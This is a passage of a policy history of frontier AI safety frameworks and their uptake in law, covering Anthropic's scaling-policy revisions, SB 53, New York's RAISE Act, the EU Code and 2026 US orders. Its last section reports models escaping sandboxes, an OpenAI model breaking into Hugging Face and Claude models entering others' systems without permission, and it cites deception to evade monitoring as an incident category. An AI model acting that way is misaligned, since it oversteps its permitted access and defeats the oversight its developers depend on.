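The table compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as of spring 2025, when all three used capability thresholds in much the same way. Each framework also had thresholds that the table omits, and each company has since revised its framework or may still do so.

| Company and danger | Capability threshold | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft |
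| OpenAI, weapons | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Sufficient safeguards before release |
| Google DeepMind, weapons | The model significantly helps people with few resources to cause mass casualties | An internal body must accept the case for safety before general release |
| Anthropic, AI research | The model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | A written case that the company has reduced the risk from misaligned models to an acceptable level, plus stronger security |
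| OpenAI, AI research | The model is worth as much as giving each researcher a skilled mid-career engineer | Stronger security |
| Google DeepMind, AI research | The model speeds up AI progress well beyond its historical rate | Stronger security |

The three companies' weapons thresholds are nearly the same. All three worried about an amateur who becomes dangerous with a model's help, which was METR's example in 2023. Their thresholds for AI research differ more. One concerns a junior employee, another an experienced assistant, and the third the speed of the whole field, so the same model could cross one of them years before another.

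OpenAI also said in its version that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote that its measures would benefit society much less unless other developers adopted similar ones. The companies were qualifying their promises because of competition well before Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026.

### Grading the frameworks

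In December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, which they drew from risk management in industries where accidents can kill many people. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and how it governs the process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

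Almost no company had set a numerical limit on the risk it would tolerate, and few had said clearly which capabilities would make them pause development. These gaps are serious because they leave a company mostly free to decide what it will do once the condition in an if-then commitment is met.

There are reasons to be cautious about the marks. Airlines can quantify their risk because there have been many flights and some crashes, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. One member of the team, Simeon Campos, had argued since October 2023 that RSPs were a poor form of risk management, so the harsh verdict was unsurprising. The study also graded only what the companies had written.

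### Anthropic's revisions before 2026

Anthropic's policy has the longest history of any framework. This summary follows the company's log of every change, which appears in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First policy |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Downgraded the self-replication threshold, added one for AI research, and relaxed the testing schedule |
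| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes, and dropped the promise to define each level's successor in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrowed the list of thieves that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Rewrote the policy |
| 3.1 to 3.3 | April and May 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold, revised the one for novel weapons, and changed the rules on outside review |
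| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised the AI research threshold again, and restricted who sees the full risk reports |

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy turned self-replication from a threshold into a "checkpoint". A model that reached it would face more tests but would not automatically need stronger safeguards. Anthropic had decided that self-replication at the level it first chose did not justify ASL-3. The original threshold, the AI safety community's most distinctive contribution to the tests, had lasted 13 months. Its replacement, a threshold for automating AI research, came from the same community's concerns, so the change looks more like a revision within that community than a defeat for it.

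In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy updates page that it finished one round of tests three days late and left some basic elicitation techniques out of others. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which seems right. But it responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, on the grounds that rushing makes tests worse. That is plausible, but a company that simply found the rule inconvenient would give the same reason.

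### The one time a threshold was tested

The first RSPs had no good way to handle test results that showed neither low nor high risk. Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025, when it was about to release Claude Opus 4. Its models could by then pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high.

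Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had required the company to make the case that a model was far enough below a capability threshold, or else act as though the model might have crossed it. So Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. These included classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen users' requests and Claude's answers and block material that could help with chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards also included new controls against the theft of model weights.

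Anthropic's classifiers are the best evidence that an RSP can change what a company does. Anthropic writes that it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with its policy, and that the burden on its operations was reasonable. This is the company's own account, but the safeguards are real, and customers have good reason to dislike them because they block some harmless biology questions.

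Eight days before Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Until then, the policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that gets round a model's safeguards) than through theft by an employee. The argument is reasonable, but the timing is harder to defend, because a commitment does little to constrain a company that can loosen it the week before it applies.

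Anthropic then supported a large trial in a working laboratory to find out how dangerous its models were. The results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". It undermines METR's hope that optimists and pessimists could support the same policy. They can agree in advance to stop if a model proves dangerous, but they will disagree about whether it has when the evidence is unclear.

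### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic, led its development.

The biggest change in Anthropic's new policy was to remove the promise to pause. Earlier versions had committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. At higher safety levels, the old policy would have required protection against theft by most state-backed hackers. The new one only recommends this for the industry, and it no longer defines a series of future safety levels. It also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and its references to hacking, without explanation. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may consider these risks unlikely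 to become catastrophic. That judgement looks worse for hacking after the British institute's results of December 2026.

Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards, the executive role responsible for the policy, the channel for staff to report violations, and an annual outside check on whether it follows its procedures.

The additions are mostly about disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report in which it assesses the overall danger from its models, including some used only internally, and explains why it decided to proceed. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company will publicly grade itself on but doesn't promise to meet. Outside experts must review a Risk Report if it covers a model above the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important information.

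Anthropic still promises to delay in two narrow cases. In the first, it has, or is about to have, a model above the AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. In the second, all competitors with such models have shown that they can contain the risk, and Anthropic will hold back until it is at least as safe as they are. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either case applies.

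### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that if one developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the one that stopped will lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

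Anthropic had also expected that reaching a threshold would help convince governments and other companies to act. But the ambiguous test results were weak evidence to outsiders, and American politics had turned against regulation. The higher safety levels also required measures that no company could carry out alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

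Williams and Freund give another reason, which may be the most persuasive. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause. That gave the company an incentive to conclude that its models had not crossed the threshold.

The collective-action argument is sound as far as it goes, but it could have been made just as well in 2023. METR had described the problem in its first account, and in its first policy Anthropic had expressly refused to treat a rival's dangerous model as an excuse. By 2026, however, models were close to the levels that required demanding safeguards. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, gave a bleaker reading, saying that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing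 and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models.

### Was it a broken promise?

Many people in the AI safety community thought Anthropic's responsible scaling policy (RSP) was binding. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him so more than a dozen times. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces a 2023 exchange in which Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, scolded a critic for saying that the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the relevant sentence in bold. Eliezer Yudkowsky, however, wrote that he had never believed in the policy and so did not feel betrayed.

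Some critics did not want the old policy back. Habryka called it unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but also thought people who break promises should be held accountable. thezvi took a similar view and gave the company credit for admitting the change before it had to. The complaint was that Anthropic had won recruits and goodwill with a promise it wasn't going to keep.

Anthropic's defenders point out that the policy always allowed for revision and had an escape clause. The strength of that defence depends on which version people relied on. In version 1.0, as Williams and Freund explain, the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe. Ordinary commercial competition did not qualify. Version 2.0 widened the clause to cover any developer that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent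 safeguards. People who relied on the pledge in 2023 therefore have a strong complaint, but those who relied on it in 2025 have a weaker one, because the wider clause was already in the footnotes. Even the wider clause applied only if another developer was going to cross the line first, whereas version 3.0 lets Anthropic go first.

Williams and Freund began with a "rather negative" view of the new policy and became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three options if it couldn't build the required safeguards in time. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the pledge and invoke the escape clause, which would tempt it to understate the danger it was adding. Or it could drop the pledge and say so. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

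They still worried that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that a report of high risk will alarm the public less than a pause would. They also worried that other companies might weaken their own promises without adding any of the new reports. Another concern was that Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact.

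The Roadmap's early results are encouraging but modest. Within six weeks, Anthropic had met its goal of launching ambitious security research projects, though launching projects is easier than completing them. A harder goal was to build an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal for its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons in October 2026, almost three months early.

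### The threshold of November 2026

The new policy's highest threshold concerns AI that automates AI research. Anthropic considers it met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in part because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

"Double" here means two years' worth of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year of progress multiplies a model's effective computation by 9, because hardware use and efficiency each triple. Doubling the rate would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81 in a year.

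In August 2026 Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by a factor of less than 2. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR examined the unpublished version of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97. In the example above, using 1.97 instead of 2 would mean growth of about 76 times instead of 81, a difference no one could measure with confidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

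On 10 November Anthropic told investors, in an amendment to its share prospectus, that it had met its most serious threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what its current models had done. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Outsiders can't check the judgement, because Anthropic has withheld some of the forecasts behind it. Still, Anthropic made the admission when it was about to sell shares, which is some support for the theory that companies will be franker when an admission doesn't oblige them to stop.

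According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

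The policy's planned responses to the threshold include security research, closer monitoring and outside review, but no pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents the company's actions as voluntary first steps towards laws he wants, but still rejects a full stop to AI development as neither feasible nor desirable. In April, thezvi had promised to admit error publicly if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a real cost to itself. A six-week pause is not very long, and its cost is debatable, since Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares jumped on the news.

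## What legislators took from company policies

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because it was only company policy. A law would have been harder to drop, and METR had hoped from the start that responsible scaling policies would lead to laws. In its 2023 account, companies would try out tests and safeguards, outsiders would criticise them, and governments could then borrow working methods and hire experienced people. METR expected outsiders to seek higher standards than developers had imposed on themselves, and it didn't want regulators simply to copy the policies.

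By late 2026 California had put the core of the company policies into law, New York was about to do the same, and the European Union had gone further than either. The California and New York laws require less than companies once promised in their strictest policies.

### President Biden's executive order

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that could seriously threaten national security or public health. Companies developing these models had to tell the federal government about their current and planned training runs, their protections against theft of the weights, and the results of their red-team tests. Until officials wrote a fuller technical definition, these requirements applied to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The threshold was a thousand times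 lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

The order did not specify which test results would be too dangerous or what a company should do about them. A developer whose model could design a pathogen would have complied by reporting this. The order set no penalty of its own, but it relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that makes it a crime to wilfully refuse to supply such information.

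The definition listed three dangers: help for non-experts who want weapons of mass destruction, powerful hacking, and the evasion of human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The frontier AI white paper of July 2023 had used the same phrase, with "and" in place of "or". The order left out the white paper's other example, tailored disinformation. The drafters almost certainly got the shared phrase from the founding network's writing, directly or through someone who had copied it, but the match doesn't show what else they read.

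In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports. It had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, which ended the order's reporting requirement.

### California's SB 1047

When METR introduced RSPs, it cited a press release from Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. In February 2024 Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047. Its sponsors, the groups that helped develop and promote it, were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth organisation Encode Justice, and the economic policy group Economic Security California Action.

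The bill would have required much more than a published policy. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the successor bill, summarises the earlier bill's requirements. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed a safety protocol, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, which included mass casualties. The bill would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor.

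Under the bill, a developer whose model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum penalty for a first offence would always have exceeded $10 million.

An early draft, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would also have created a Frontier Model Division to review annual certifications from developers and charge them fees. This was the closest California came to licensing, although developers would have certified themselves. Legislators removed the division in August 2024, after Anthropic asked them to.

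OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules, and Meta worried about the bill's effect on models with downloadable weights. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out the largest models, which could create a "false sense of security" if smaller ones proved equally dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. But a year later he signed SB 53, which also singles out the largest models and ignores the setting. SB 53 requires much less of their developers, which probably explains the change better than the reasons in his message.

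### The California expert report

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Its leaders were Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. Their final report, published in June 2025, created no duties or penalties, but SB 53 put several of its recommendations into law.

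The group wanted developers to disclose their models' risks and how they had addressed them. It also favoured assessments by outsiders, reports of adverse events, and compute thresholds that officials could revise or replace. It advised policymakers to focus on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. Anthropic's first policy had measured misuse against much the same baseline.

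One of the group's arguments for disclosure came from public health. Tobacco companies had known that smoking caused lung cancer and hidden it. AI developers likewise know more than anyone else about their models' dangers, so the group wanted that knowledge made public before the harm became obvious. This argument doesn't depend on any belief about superintelligence. But the report also warned that sufficiently capable AI systems might learn to deceive their overseers, a longstanding worry of the AI safety community.

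### SB 53

Newsom signed Wiener's second bill on 29 September 2025. In its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature acknowledged that the bill's main idea came from the major developers, which had already established frontier AI frameworks "as an industry best practice". It added that not all developers reported enough, so the state would make reporting mandatory.

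The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies that pass both the compute threshold and the revenue test. Each must do the following:

- Write, publish and obey a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The company must review it every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days.
- Publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, including how far outsiders took part.
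- Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessed risks from models it uses internally, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.
- Report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- Give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and publish basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses. Neither large nor smaller developers may retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers. The law has applied since 1 January 2026. A large developer that breaks the rules on frameworks, reports or false statements can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the fine.

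The bill had been stronger earlier. In July, members proposed amendments to add capability thresholds and annual outside audits, according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The audits would have started in 2030, to give an auditing industry time to grow. Developers would also have had to disclose whether they could shut a model down in an emergency.

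Legislators kept the thresholds but dropped the audits and the shutdown disclosure. By September, they had also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes these changes to opponents' concerns. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, both industry groups, opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it.

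At least one change made the bill stricter. The July version defined a catastrophe as more than 100 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The final law lowered the threshold for deaths and injuries to 50. Both versions cover far smaller disasters than Anthropic's 2023 examples of catastrophe, which were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

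SB 53 also resembles Anthropic's first policy in how it treats information available elsewhere. The law doesn't count the risk from information that people can already get in much the same form from another source, unless that source is a foundation model. Anthropic's policy similarly excluded competitors' language models from its baseline.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in June 2025. That version prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to change it. In her memorandum, Hochul complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier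 AI Developers* (2026).

The amended act, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, drops the prohibition. Large developers must publish and follow a framework and file disclosures with the state, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models*. They have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that legislators also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

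New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of early December 2026 nobody has to comply with it. Newsom had called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York largely followed it. But New York also gave its Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules, so the department could add detail without another bill. California's Office of Emergency Services mostly can't do that.

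### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. According to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic committed to signing it that month, while Meta refused. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act and show its compliance another way.

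The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to the systemic-risk models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text with a statement from the drafting chairs, who had assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. Each signatory must write a framework and complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. *The EU Code of Practice*, a published talk, lists four dangers that signatories must always examine: loss of control, hacking, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

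A signatory must also estimate when its models will reach the next level of danger. It must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model, including at least five randomly chosen samples from every relevant test, which makes it harder to show officials only reassuring examples. After release, outside evaluators generally get free access to the model, including a version with as few safeguards as possible.

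The deadlines for reporting incidents in the European compliance document depend on the harm. A company has two days if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for a serious injury. The five-day category includes a model copying its own weights out of the company, which was the concern behind ARC Evals' replication tests.

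These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### Elements kept and dropped

The table shows what happened to seven elements of the 2023 proposals in the five texts written as rules. "Kept" means the element is still recognisable, even if the legislators added details.

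| Element | Biden order | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Absent | Kept | Kept | Kept | Changed: the AI Office gets the full text |
| Capability thresholds | Absent | Changed: a general test of "unreasonable risk" | Kept, but the company sets them | Kept, but the company sets them | Kept, and they must be measurable |
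| Evaluations | Changed: companies report results | Kept | Changed: companies describe their own methods and summarise results | Changed, as in SB 53 | Kept, to the state of the art |
| Incident reports | Absent | Kept: 72 hours | Kept: 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Kept: 72 hours | Kept: 2 to 15 days |
| Outside audit | Absent | Kept | Changed: companies disclose any use of outsiders | Changed, as in SB 53 | Changed: outside evaluators, with exceptions |
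| Duty to pause | Absent | Changed: no release at unreasonable risk | Absent | Absent | Kept, but the company sets the criteria |
| Licensing | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Legislators most often adopted the elements that require a company to write something down. They least often adopted those that would let somebody else overrule the company, and none of the five included licensing, which would have given regulators the most power.

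### One clause in three versions

The clause on what happens at a threshold shows how the idea changed. Suppose the company from the earlier example, whose new model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, is due to launch it next week, but the safeguards need another three months.

Under METR's proposal, the model would have passed a limit beyond which it is "unsafe to continue scaling", and the company would not deploy the model, even internally, until the company could prevent misuse.

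SB 53 requires the company to describe how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it applies safeguards in response, and how it reviews them "as part of the decision to deploy". At California's threshold, a developer has to assess the model and decide whether to deploy it, rather than stop as METR's limit required. The company could still launch the model, provided that it published the required summary and its own framework didn't forbid it.

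If the framework does forbid it, the launch could cost the company $1 million. SB 53 can therefore turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty, which is an improvement over a policy nobody can enforce. But it also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to break. A company can also weaken its framework, as Anthropic weakened its policy in February 2026, if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

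The Code is much closer to METR's version. The company must define levels of risk in terms of what models can do, including at least one level higher than its model has reached. It must leave a safety margin, partly because testers may have failed to draw out the model's full abilities. It may proceed with development, release or use only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again.

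Under the Code, the company would have to postpone the launch unless it could justify releasing the model with unfinished safeguards. It would still apply criteria it wrote itself, but it would have to give the AI Office its reasoning with almost no redactions. The Commission can fine the company if it fails to meet its duties under the AI Act.

### What came from elsewhere

Some of the most useful provisions, such as whistleblower protections, have little to do with RSPs. California employment law already protected employees who reported lawbreaking, and SB 53 extended that protection to staff who report catastrophic risks even if nobody has broken a law. People worried about advanced AI did much to bring this about, including some inside AI companies. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which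 the California State Assembly analysis of SB 1047 quotes. The frontier AI white paper had also recommended whistleblower protections. In Europe, the Code's chairs thought the existing protections left a gap and asked the AI Office for a dedicated reporting channel.

SB 1047's prohibition on "unreasonable risk" resembles the law of negligence and defective products, under which courts have long asked whether a manufacturer was careful enough. The Code borrows more directly from product-safety law, referring to "placing a model on the market" and to withdrawing or recalling it. These terms fit a model that runs on the company's own servers but fit badly once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, which is the proliferation problem described in the white paper.

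"Systemic risk" was also an established term in EU regulation, used in a 2022 law on large online platforms. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* explains that in the AI Act the term can include harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole. This covers much more than the catastrophes in METR's examples, which helps explain why the Code's list includes harmful manipulation.

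Incident reporting has mixed origins. The 2023 paper on dangerous-capability evaluations had suggested that developers report worrying test results. But the California experts used the term "adverse events", which comes from medicine, and SB 53 mostly covers harm that has already happened. The main exception is that a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

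### Karnofsky's assessment

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design RSPs and later led Anthropic's rewrite of its own, said in February 2026 that the requirement to have something like an RSP makes up a substantial part of the most promising regulation that has passed or come close to passing. But he didn't think governments had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or a pause under stated conditions. He said that in the political climate at the time, it was much easier to require what companies already did than what none of them did.

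The texts of the California and New York laws support most of this. Neither law specifies safeguards that a model must have or a level of danger at which a company must stop work, so a company with a weak framework can comply by following that framework.

The Code is a partial exception. It requires companies to stop if risk is not acceptable, although the effect of this rule depends heavily on whether the AI Office is willing to reject a company's definition of acceptable risk. The Code also restricts what companies can leave out of their security plans. The plans must address insider threats, for example, whereas Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 standard two months before the Code appeared. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". CSET was founded with money from Open Philanthropy,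 but the comparison with Anthropic's standard supports its judgement at least on insider threats.

Karnofsky's claim that governments haven't come close is more doubtful. Legislatures in California and New York passed bills that prohibited the release of models with unreasonable risks, and California's SB 1047 also required the ability to shut a model down. Neither bill included a detailed schedule of safeguards or a pause of the kind METR described. Still, SB 1047 needed only Newsom's signature to become law. The governor was the obstacle in both states, which suggests that a different governor might have signed a considerably stricter law.

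His explanation fits the framework requirement well, since the legislature itself found that companies had already adopted the practice. It fits less well with the regular summaries of internal risks that California requires, which were not standard practice in the industry. Anthropic promised regular Risk Reports only in February 2026, after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic had its own reasons for the change, but by then companies were also learning from the laws. In November 2025, even METR based its model policy for developers, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), primarily on the European Code.

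## Adoption where the founding network had little access

The US federal government after January 2025 and the Chinese government are better places than California to see whether policymakers would reach similar ideas on their own. The founding network had few allies in either government, whereas in California the political arm of the Center for AI Safety helped develop and promote SB 1047. If the four ideas depended on the network's control of the agenda, they should have faded in Washington once its people lost access, and should hardly have appeared in Beijing. Officials with no loyalty to the network should have kept or revived at least some of the ideas if these had persuaded outsiders.

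### Washington turns against AI safety

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. Weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that the future would be won "by building", not "by hand-wringing about safety". Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes the administration as systematically dismantling Biden's safety efforts in its first year. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed agencies to find and remove unnecessary regulatory barriers to AI, though Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) notes that the plan also had a section on national security risks.

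Some of the hostility was personal. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk in early 2026, although that dispute was about limits on military use of Claude, not extinction risk. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a "MAGA bogeyman".

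The US government kept its AI testing institute through these changes. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. CAISI continued testing, as Britain's institute had after dropping the word "safety" from its name four months earlier.

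CAISI's agreements to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that CAISI renegotiated them to reflect the new administration's priorities. CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* lists evaluations before release among the terms. Developers may hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testing models in that state distinguishes a dangerous-capability evaluation from an ordinary product test, so the core of the practice continued under the new administration.

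CAISI was not a very independent adopter, though. The institute had appointed Paul Christiano head of safety in 2024, and it already had methods and contacts when the administration changed. The new officials may have thought the tests were worth keeping, or they may just not have stopped them yet.

### A capability threshold for hacking

The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 is better evidence, because inertia can't explain a new policy. That spring Anthropic had kept its Claude Mythos model from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. Axios reports that this caused panic in Washington and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos. The House Republican Policy Committee justified the order by citing models that can find unknown vulnerabilities and write working attacks with little human help. A legal commentary on Mondaq called the order a notable departure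 for an administration that had resisted anything that might slow AI down.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs officials to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model qualifies, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement.

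Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing. The earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that some people in the industry had wanted 14 days.

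The order's text refers only to cyber capabilities, though some summaries describe its threshold as an amount of computation. Its definition of "covered frontier model" is therefore closer than anything in the American state laws to the white paper's July 2023 definition, which depended on danger. Although the administration disliked the AI safety community, it had arrived at a test for a dangerous ability and a threshold that triggered a consequence.

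Crossing the NSA's threshold has little consequence, however. The government gets an early look at the model, but the developer doesn't have to add any safeguards. The threshold also leaves out biological weapons and loss of control. The NSA knows far more about hacking than METR does, so it could have independently thought of measuring hacking ability.

The founding network's influence on the June order probably came through Anthropic, which built Mythos and warned about it. But the government's own experts could test the model rather than rely on Anthropic's claims, so this influence looks much more like persuasion than agenda control.

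### Who wrote the White House accord

Over the summer of 2026, AI models began to cause the kind of trouble the AI safety community had long predicted. One of OpenAI's models got around a system meant to keep it off the web and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other people's systems without permission. Meta also disclosed an incident. Amodei and others called for slower development.

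On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but neither company signed it.

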